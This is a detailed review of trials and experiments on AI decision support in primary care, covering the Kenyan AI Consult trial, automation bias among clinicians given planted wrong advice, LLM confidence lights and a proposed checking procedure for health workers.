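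A rough calculation suggests that the stethoscope's real effect was smaller than 2.33. If the patients examined were three times as likely as the average registered patient to have new heart failure that year, doctors would have diagnosed about 73 of them without the device. Multiplying that number by 2.33 would have added 97 diagnoses and raised the total in those practices by about 7%, well above the 2% consistent with the main analysis. The lower end of the per-protocol range, 1.28, would be consistent with it. The stethoscope may well have helped some patients, but probably far fewer than the headlines implied.

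It also raised many false alarms. Two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure did not have it when checked with a blood test or heart scan. That is tolerable if patients have the blood test before being referred, since the test is much cheaper than a hospital appointment. A clinic that can't do the test would have to send three people to hospital for each case it found.

Other trials have found more disease with similar software. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes an American trial in which AI read the electrocardiograms of patients from 120 primary care teams. With AI, doctors diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% without it, or about one extra diagnosis per 200 patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* reports a trial with 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women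 in Nigerian hospitals, in which an AI stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of finding the same problem. The most likely reason the trials' results differ is how much each relied on busy doctors to pick up a new device. If so, a clinic should find out who will use a tool, and when in the visit, before it compares accuracy figures.

### AI advice for clinical officers in Kenya

AI Consult runs inside the medical record, which avoids the problem of devices going unused. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested it at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). As a clinical officer types, an LLM (GPT-4o) reads the record and shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones, along with advice. The officer doesn't have to ask for this feedback and can ignore it.

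The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without. They randomised officers rather than individual patients because what an officer learned from the AI with one patient would probably affect how they treated the next. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, whom they phoned on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harms such as a missed diagnosis, a late referral or death. Family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

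Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of treatment failure with AI were slightly higher before adjustment and lower after it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Such a reversal can occur when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Suppose there are only two clinics, and AI reduces failures by a quarter at both:

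| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

AI looks worse overall only because more of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. Adjusting for clinic removes this effect by comparing patients within the same clinic.

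The Kenyan groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic saw 1.9% and 13%. With only about six officers per clinic, chance can easily produce such gaps. This imbalance is the most likely explanation for the reversal, which Agweyu and colleagues do not explain, but confirming it would require the failure rate at each clinic.

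The adjusted result is therefore the better guide. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker support than 14 independent estimates would give, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. By the standard formula, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients.

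### Better notes, similar care

The clearest gain was in the notes. Doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the recorded diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. On all three, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI.

These ratings may overstate the improvement in care, because officers could copy the AI's text into the record, and a well-written treatment plan doesn't prove that the patient received the treatment. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific decisions they examined. The groups were similar in antibiotic use for fever, treatment for malaria and new diagnoses of high blood pressure. The only referral decision they reported separately was sending malnourished children to a nutritionist. There were 44 such referrals among 130 children with AI and 35 among 120 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

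An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, using an almost identical tool, had looked more promising. According to Agweyu and colleagues' summary, notes became more complete, staff followed clinical standards more closely, and errors in diagnosis and treatment fell.

The trial and the earlier study measured different things, so their results do not conflict. Most of the trial's patients had infections or fevers, which often clear up even after a mistake, and about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. Other mistakes, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, cause harm years later. Reducing errors is still worthwhile, but a health ministry that had seen only the earlier study might have expected failed treatments to drop within weeks.

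The AI cost about four US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, but the researchers chose that comparison only after the trial and didn't count the full cost of running the system. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

### A review of 1,000 red alerts

The AI issued a red alert when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. The panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. They rated it neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, including 11 in the worst category.

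Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 284 cases. At most 195 of the other 716 responses followed the advice fully, so at least 521 set aside some or all of it. Staff in these clinics evidently dismissed good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

That may partly explain why generally sound advice had so little effect on patients. Getting officers to act on correct alerts might do more than improving the alerts' accuracy, but pressure to comply would also make officers more likely to follow the 4% of alerts that were unsafe.

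The review has a large gap because it covers only cases in which the AI raised a red alert. If the AI showed green for a child with early meningitis, the panel would not have reviewed the case. To find such cases, doctors would have to check a sample of green results against what later happened to the patients.

### A chatbot that writes the referral report

The last trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot called PreA at two tertiary hospitals in western China. PreA asked patients about their symptoms before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomised patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed the results for 2,069 of them.

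Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't. Help from staff made no significant difference. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report and four seconds on the control report, so the net saving was about 65 seconds per patient. For a doctor who sees 28 patients in a shift, that adds up to about half an hour.

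Patients took over some of the doctors' work, spending about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time with chatbot and doctor rose from 4.4 to about 6.7 minutes. *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026) makes this point and questions whether shortening such brief consultations is a benefit. Little is lost if the doctor skips questions the chatbot has already asked, but the patient may be worse off if the doctor skips the examination, and the trial can't distinguish between the two.

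Specialists rated how well the report supported coordinated care at 3.69 out of 5 with PreA and 1.73 without it. Basu objects that the control report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any structured report would have scored higher. The doctors could also see which kind of report they had, and patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have raised their ratings.

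The objection matters less in China, where specialists often have no referral letter because so many patients bypass the clinic. The trial shows that a chatbot's report is better than having almost no information. In Mrs Banda's country, a useful trial would compare the chatbot's report with the nurse's referral form, and PreA might have a much smaller advantage or none.

The trial also did not check PreA's diagnoses against a reliable standard, or count repeat visits or harm to patients. The researchers compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The two agreed in about two-thirds of cases and disagreed in 3% to 6%. In the rest, the specialist had left the relevant part of the notes blank. But the specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes, so agreement could mean either that PreA was right or that the specialist had adopted its mistake.

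Tao and colleagues checked for this influence by training a program to distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who hadn't. The program did little better than chance, which they take as evidence that doctors were not copying the AI. Basu considers this weaker evidence than a record of which suggestions each doctor accepted, changed or rejected. The doctors' feedback also gives reason for doubt. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features, so they were evidently paying attention to them. Researchers could test for the influence directly by putting a wrong diagnosis into some reports for simulated patients, as the earlier experiments on anchoring did.

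### From better process to better health

Of these five trials, only the Kenyan one measured whether patients got better, and it found no clear difference. The other four measured steps that should lead to better health, some much more directly than others.

Attendance at an eye clinic is a fairly close proxy for preserved sight. Cleland and colleagues cite evidence that timely treatment can prevent blindness in 95% of people with sight-threatening retinopathy. If the hospital has a working laser and staff to use it, doubling attendance should save some people's sight, although the Tanzanian trial was too small to show this. The gain would be smaller if the additional patients had milder disease than those who would have come anyway, or if they did not return for later treatment sessions.

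A new diagnosis of heart failure is further from improving a patient's health, since the patient still has to get and take the right medicines. Better notes and shorter consultations are further still. They could help patients, for example if the next doctor finds an important fact sooner or a nurse has time for another patient, but the Kenyan results show that notes can improve considerably without a detectable change in health. The trials therefore give a clinic a stronger reason to provide same-day eye results than to buy an AI adviser in the hope of reducing treatment failures.

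### Harms too rare for these trials

The Kenyan researchers judged that AI had caused none of the serious harms they recorded. Fourteen patients treated with AI support and 17 treated without it were hospitalised or died. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with AI preventing most of these events or nearly doubling them.

The very small number of events, 31, limits such a comparison. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare outcomes. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. A trial would need about 120,000 patients, with roughly 380 hospitalisations and deaths in total, to detect a one-quarter fall in these events from 3.7 to about 2.7 per 1,000. Randomising officers instead of patients would raise the number of patients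 to about 180,000, using the same allowance for this design as in the original trial. Agweyu and colleagues decided that extending the trial was not feasible.

A harm that only AI could cause, such as advice that invents a test result, would be easier to recognise but could still be too rare to appear in a trial. If a trial finds no cases of a harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of patients. For the 4,693 Kenyan patients in the AI group, that would be about one in 1,560. At that rate, a network with half a million visits a year would have about 320 cases annually.

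The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral when they arrived, for whom a bad referral decision would be most dangerous. It lost 61 patients to follow-up with AI and 29 without it, and people who have died or gone to another hospital can be hard to reach by phone. Fourteen days of follow-up is also too short to reveal the harm from a missed cancer.

Larger trials would solve only some of these problems. Researchers can also have a specialist examine everyone, as in the Hong Kong trial of retinal scans, and count missed cases instead of waiting for rare injuries. The Tanzanian researchers similarly had expert graders read every photograph. A tool like AI Consult is harder to check this way because it covers hundreds of conditions, and no single examination can show which of them it has missed.

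## Experiments on how clinicians check AI recommendations

The safety of a general AI adviser depends heavily on the clinicians who read its advice. They may accept wrong advice (automation bias), or they may reject correct advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers often did. An experiment can measure both mistakes only if it gives participants both correct and wrong advice.

Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product should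 be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so these results don't show how many errors would get through in a hospital. But if specialists can be misled this badly in their own field, a community health worker's signature on the AI's advice is weak evidence that the advice is right.

### Nigerian health workers and an AI second opinion

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well community workers check AI advice, using 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. One of 21 community health extension workers, who train for three years, saw each patient and wrote a care plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, so the AI never affected anyone's care. The physician later rated the worker's original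 and revised plans without being told which was which. In the first weeks, a software error always put the original plan first, so the researchers used ratings only from the last 491 visits.

After receiving the LLM's advice, the workers changed prescriptions in 54% of visits, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. They reported after 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, and given the margin of error, a fall of more than about four percentage points is unlikely. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (36% compared with 38%) but contained more tests that the physicians considered useless.

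Changes to laboratory test orders were also mixed. After reading the advice, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one test in each group was positive. The worker who dropped the positive malaria test had received correct advice from the LLM to confirm a positive result before giving treatment, but removed the test and kept the medicine.

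The LLM made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, and workers followed 34% of them. To find out whether they had chosen well, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each recommendation with the physician's own plan. Of all the recommendations, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's. Of those the workers followed, 58% did. Workers choosing at random would have done almost as well. The study's averages imply the following rates:

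| Type of recommendation | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |

Workers were fairly good at rejecting poor advice for patients but could hardly distinguish useful tests from useless ones, probably because choosing tests well requires judging how likely a disease is, a skill that comes with more medical training. The comparison treats the physician's plan as correct and covers tests and treatment, not referral. Workers would normally have referred the patient to a physician in 77% of visits.

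### What reviewers of the notes could not see

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes of 59 patients to academic physicians who had never met them. Two reviewers judged each patient's original and revised plans, again without being told which was which. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones, a clear improvement. The treating physicians, who had examined the same patients, found errors in 93% of the original plans and about 90% of the revised ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The reviewers judged the revised plan less harmful three times as often as they judged the original less harmful, while the treating physicians preferred the original slightly more often.

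A reviewer who has only the notes can judge whether a plan fits what the worker wrote down. If the worker never asked about a symptom, it will be missing from both the notes and the LLM's input. The plan can then fit the notes perfectly and still be wrong for the patient. LLMs are also good at making plans look complete, and a reviewer can see that completeness on paper whether or not it matters.

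Another possible explanation is that the academic reviewers and treating physicians valued blood pressure treatment differently. Most of their disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM prompted more treatment. The reviewers had more training and may have been right to value this treatment more highly. The physicians may have doubted that patients would keep taking the tablets, or considered blood pressure a side issue in a visit about something else. The 59 patients were also selected, mainly because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans.

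Studies that judge AI advice only from notes should be read more cautiously. They can show that the record improved, but to show that care improved, researchers need a clinician who has examined the patient, a test result or a later outcome. The Kenyan trial found much better ratings for the notes but no clear change in how patients fared.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether physicians trained to use AI still accept wrong advice from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received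 the advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

Physicians given advice without planted errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases where all the advice was sound, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points before adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

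Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result will also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. This is a good objection because every physician in the trial had advice from the same source. It also fits the simulator experiment described earlier, in which a family doctor's wrong diagnosis misled physicians and students without any AI.

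To tell whether the wrong information or trust in the machine caused the harm, researchers would need another group that reads the same wrong text but believes a senior colleague wrote it. If scores fell equally in both groups, the wrong information would explain the harm. Any further fall in the group that saw the ChatGPT label would be due to trust in the machine. A group given no advice would show how much of the gap between correct and wrong advice is harm and how much is the loss of good advice. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because courses about AI would do little for a nurse who trusts a wrong referral letter just as much.

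### How doctors do without the advice

Other experiments have included a comparison without AI, though not one with a human adviser. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US hospital clinicians cases of acute breathlessness based on real patients. The clinicians had to decide on treatment for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any of which could be present together. On the decisions that the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time, and those who saw the AI's wrong predictions were right 50% of the time. Wrong advice was therefore worse than none. (Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed a little.)

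*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors and AI independently make the same mistake. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% where the doctor couldn't. By these figures, about two-thirds of the shared errors would have happened anyway, because the same symptoms misled both. The difference could be due to chance, and the true effect could be much larger or close to zero.

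The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The researchers' affiliations include the assistant's manufacturer. The doctors without AI were not allowed to look anything up, which makes the gain look larger than it would in a normal clinic.

### When the AI declines to answer

Systems that leave uncertain cases to a clinician work as intended only if clinicians then behave as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption. In one group, they replaced the model's wrong predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

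When the AI gave no prediction, accuracy recovered to 55%, about halfway between the 50% with wrong advice and the 62% without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. Some probably took the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had been required to confirm beforehand that it was not. The effect was small among clinicians who had used decision support before, though they were also older and more often physicians.

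In a referral programme, the equivalent mistake is to read a grey result as green and send the patient home. A clinic could reduce the risk by replacing the neutral message with an instruction, such as "This eye has not been checked. Take another photograph or refer." The study did not test such wording.

### A warning signal from three models

In June 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. All of them received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light with a numeric rating for each recommendation.

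Three LLMs rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the colour of the light. According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange otherwise. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, roughly half the size of the loss in the first trial, though the true gain could be small. The score averages all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made physicians reject some sound advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

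A more serious doubt is whether the light would turn red for a real error. The researchers wrote the errors into the text, so the models rating it were not especially likely to make the same ones. In a clinic, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model that gave the advice. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from other companies but may still fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

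Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined LLMs used as judges, which is closer to what the traffic light does. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and it was higher among the most capable ones. If two raters each overlook 20% of an adviser's mistakes and fail independently, both will overlook the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.21, that rises to 7.4%. A green light therefore deserves less trust than agreement among three independent opinions would. A hospital that wants such a light should first test it on its adviser's past mistakes and count how often the light turns red.

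### Explanations and citations

Developers often hope that explanations will help clinicians spot bad advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies of software that explains its reading of a medical image, for example by highlighting part of it. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments and improved their performance in 23 of 34 studies. However, an explanation can improve average performance and still make wrong advice more convincing.

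*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased AI advice, and another in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. The effect of explanations depends on the reader. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a study of skin diagnosis in which explanations, including LLM-written ones, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found that trust and performance varied even among ten sonographers doing the same task.

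A citation is a kind of explanation that the reader can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, read an LLM's answer with its sources, judge whether each source supported it, and then answer again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Checking the sources helped show whether the LLM was right, because it was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians judged that a source supported its answer and on 65.8% of the rest.

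Wrong answers were most dangerous when they seemed well supported. In 48 cases, a physician began with the right answer and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the LLM's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where a source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and part of the gap may arise because physicians who already find an answer persuasive read its source more generously, but the gap is too large to ignore. Opening the source works well for catching unsupported advice, but poorly when the advice is supported and still wrong, such as a correct guideline applied to a wrong blood pressure reading.

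### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do better if they decide before reading AI advice, which could otherwise anchor them. The trial involved 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group gave their own diagnosis before the AI did, and the other read the AI's first. In both groups the AI then set out where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that chance could explain, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The group that read the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

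This trial's evidence against having physicians go first is weaker than it looks. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so relying on it usually helped. The check is meant to catch the AI's errors, but the trial doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong. When physicians typed in their own diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all of them in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Clinicians should therefore record their first view on paper or in a field that the AI can't read.

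Clinicians may abandon their first answer even after writing it down. All of Chanda and colleagues' physicians recorded an answer first, including those who abandoned 15 right answers for wrong ones when given a persuasive source. But keeping the first answer can also be a mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear photographs and then saw the AI's diagnosis. The two diagnoses differed in 499 cases, and the doctors switched to the AI's in 79.2% of them. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they switched and 31.7% of those where they didn't. With software that accurate, always keeping the first diagnosis would have caused many more errors.

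Further reflection alone may not show whether the clinician or the AI is right. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten Japanese physicians judged whether the AI's list of diagnoses was correct before giving their own. Their judgments were right 61.5% of the time, and their diagnoses were no more accurate than those of ten physicians who skipped this step. Recording a clinician's first view is useful mainly because it exposes disagreement with the AI, which the clinician can then try to resolve with new information from the patient.

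### Experience and loss of skill

Experts resisted wrong advice better than novices in several of these experiments, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports the same pattern across earlier ones. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students couldn't reliably tell whether a chatbot had helped or misled them. So a clinic that hopes its staff will catch the AI's errors depends on skills they built by working without it.

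Experiments that last an hour can't show whether years of working with AI would wear those skills away. Everett and colleagues list loss of skill among the risks of relying on AI, but their trial didn't measure it. People can evidently pick up an AI's biases quickly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students classified invented tissue samples with the help of a biased AI, and those who had been warned that it made mistakes took on less of its bias. Warnings are easy to give, but a result from students classifying coloured dots may not hold for nurses with patients. A clinic can watch for loss of skill by giving staff a few cases without AI every few months and comparing their scores over time.

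### A procedure for checking a recommendation

The procedure below has one version for the community worker and one for the specialist who receives the patient. The procedure as a whole is untested, but each step is labelled by the evidence for it. "Tested" means an experiment compared clinicians who took the step with others who didn't. "Partly tested" means an experiment examined only part of the step. "Reasoned" means the step follows from how errors arise, but no experiment supports it as a check on AI.

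| Step | Community worker | Receiving specialist | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Form your own view first | Write down where the patient should go, and how soon, before opening the advice | Read the findings and examine the patient before reading the suggested diagnosis | Tested for average accuracy, with no gain; not tested for catching errors |
| 2. Repeat the reading | Measure again or take another photograph, after checking the cuff, sensor or focus | Take a new measurement instead of relying on the letter | Reasoned |
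| 3. Look for danger signs | Go through the clinic's list, whatever the advice is | Do the same, even if the letter is marked routine | Reasoned |
| 4. Ask what the AI was not told | Check for missing symptoms, pregnancy, medicines and recent changes | Compare the letter with the patient's own account | Partly tested |
| 5. Open the source | Read the quoted guideline and the patient data behind the advice | Look at the original photograph or reading | Partly tested; can give false reassurance |
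| 6. If you disagree, take the safer route | Call a senior colleague, or choose the option that gets the patient seen sooner | Keep the more urgent category until someone has examined the patient | Reasoned |
| 7. Record why | Note the decision and the reason in a few words | Do the same, and tell the clinic what you found | Reasoned |

An obvious emergency comes before all of this. A worker who sees a seizure should call an ambulance and leave the software alone.

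Suppose Mrs Phiri's cuff is too large, as in the earlier example, and her blood pressure reads 138/88. The adviser recommends another visit next week, but the nurse has already written "hospital today" because Mrs Phiri has a severe headache. The nurse changes the cuff, measures again and gets 164/110. The headache is a danger sign in late pregnancy and would have justified a call to the hospital even if the second reading had been normal. The nurse then realises that she never entered the headache into the adviser. The five questions about grounding are a useful guide to what to look for in step 5.

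The Nigerian study provides the evidence for step 4. Abaluck and colleagues replaced the workers' description of each patient with the physician's fuller one and ran the LLM again. The number of laboratory test recommendations that agreed with the physician's plan rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient. But the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so better information solves only part of the problem.

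The safer route in step 6 is not always a referral. In the ear study, doctors and AI disagreed in 38% of assessments, and sending every such patient to hospital would soon fill the hospital. When a mistake could cause death or the loss of an eye, the worker should choose the earlier appointment. For a mild rash, a phone call or a second look in two days is enough. The worker should also be more reluctant to overrule the AI when it advises more urgent care than when it advises less, because an unnecessary trip usually does less harm than a missed emergency.

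Step 7 has to be quick or people will avoid it. The Nigerian workers reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of the workers agreed at the end that the LLM's output had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that the mandatory explanation discouraged reporting. Two or three tick boxes and an optional comment would probably collect more reports. The specialist's reply to the clinic may be the most valuable record.

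### Whether there is time

The experiments gave physicians much more time than many clinics can. The first Pakistani trial allowed 12.5 minutes for each written case, with no patient to examine, and physicians in Everett and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes. A whole consultation typically lasted 11 minutes in the Kenyan clinics, and about 4.4 minutes in the Chinese hospitals when patients hadn't used the chatbot. An AI assistant can lengthen consultations even without a formal check. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, consultations were 10.7% longer with the assistant, and the same increase would add about 70 seconds to a Kenyan visit.

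Suppose the worker needs 20 seconds to write down a first view, two minutes to repeat a reading, 45 seconds to check for danger signs, 30 seconds to ask about missing facts, 20 seconds to read a quote and 25 seconds to record the decision. These are guesses, and a clinic should replace them with its own timings. Checking a bare reference would take longer than reading a quote. Even with a quote, the steps add up to 4 minutes 20 seconds, which is about 40% of the Kenyan consultation and practically all of the Chinese one, so workers will not do all of them for every patient.

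A workable version of the checks would be shorter for most patients. The worker forms a view and looks for danger signs every time, which takes about 65 seconds, and a good consultation includes some of this anyway. The worker does the remaining steps only if they disagree with the AI, the reading is close to the referral threshold, the photograph is poor, or the advice is to send home someone with an abnormal finding. If that applies to one patient in five, the checks take an average of 1 minute 44 seconds per patient, or 52 minutes a day for 30 patients instead of 130.

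With the shorter version, if the worker and the AI both overlook the same disease and nothing else looks abnormal, no trigger applies and the patient goes home. As in screening, only re-examining a sample of those patients would show how often this happens. The specialist is also short of time, but a nurse can repeat the measurement and go through the danger signs while the patient waits. The specialist then examines the patient before reading the AI's suggestion.

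Before relying on either version, a health service could test it with actors playing patients. It would randomise workers to use the procedure or their normal routine, and give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice, including actual AI errors. It would then compare how many wrong recommendations each group caught, how many right ones they rejected, and how long the visits took.

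## Observation of deployed systems and reported incidents

Observing systems in routine use can reveal problems that a test lasting a few days, with actors instead of patients, may miss. Cameras get dirty, trained staff leave, the internet fails and patients change their phone numbers. But observers depend on records, and clinics usually know more about the patients they refer than about those they send home.

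### When no news counts as safety

Naye and colleagues found that only two of 11 studies of AI decision support in primary care had set safety outcomes in advance. They write that most of the studies relied on the absence of serious adverse events as evidence of safety. But according to their table, three studies found no serious harm from the AI, and the other eight did not report on harm to patients at all.

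A small study that finds no serious harm is also weak evidence of safety. One of the three studies had 14 patients and tested a program that helps doctors choose treatments for depression. If none of 14 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost one in five. The researchers asked about side effects every week, but those questions would not identify a patient who needed a psychiatrist and was never referred.

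These 11 studies lasted between one and 12 months, but late diagnoses and missed follow-up can take years to come to light. Naye and colleagues want researchers to specify delayed referrals and missed follow-up as safety outcomes at the start of future studies, and want them counted during routine use too. All 11 studies took place in North America or Europe, so they include no evidence from clinics in poorer countries.

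### Retinal screening in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tried out its screening software there. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. The software could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

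*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article on the fieldwork, reports that nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. It was designed to do so, but patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when the software rejected images in which they saw no disease. The software also needed an internet connection. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m., while staff screened only ten people in the first two hours.

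This history is valuable, and an accuracy study would have missed most of it. Fieldwork also misses some errors, however. The nurses could complain about rejected photographs because they saw each rejection, but they could not tell when the software had cleared a diseased eye.

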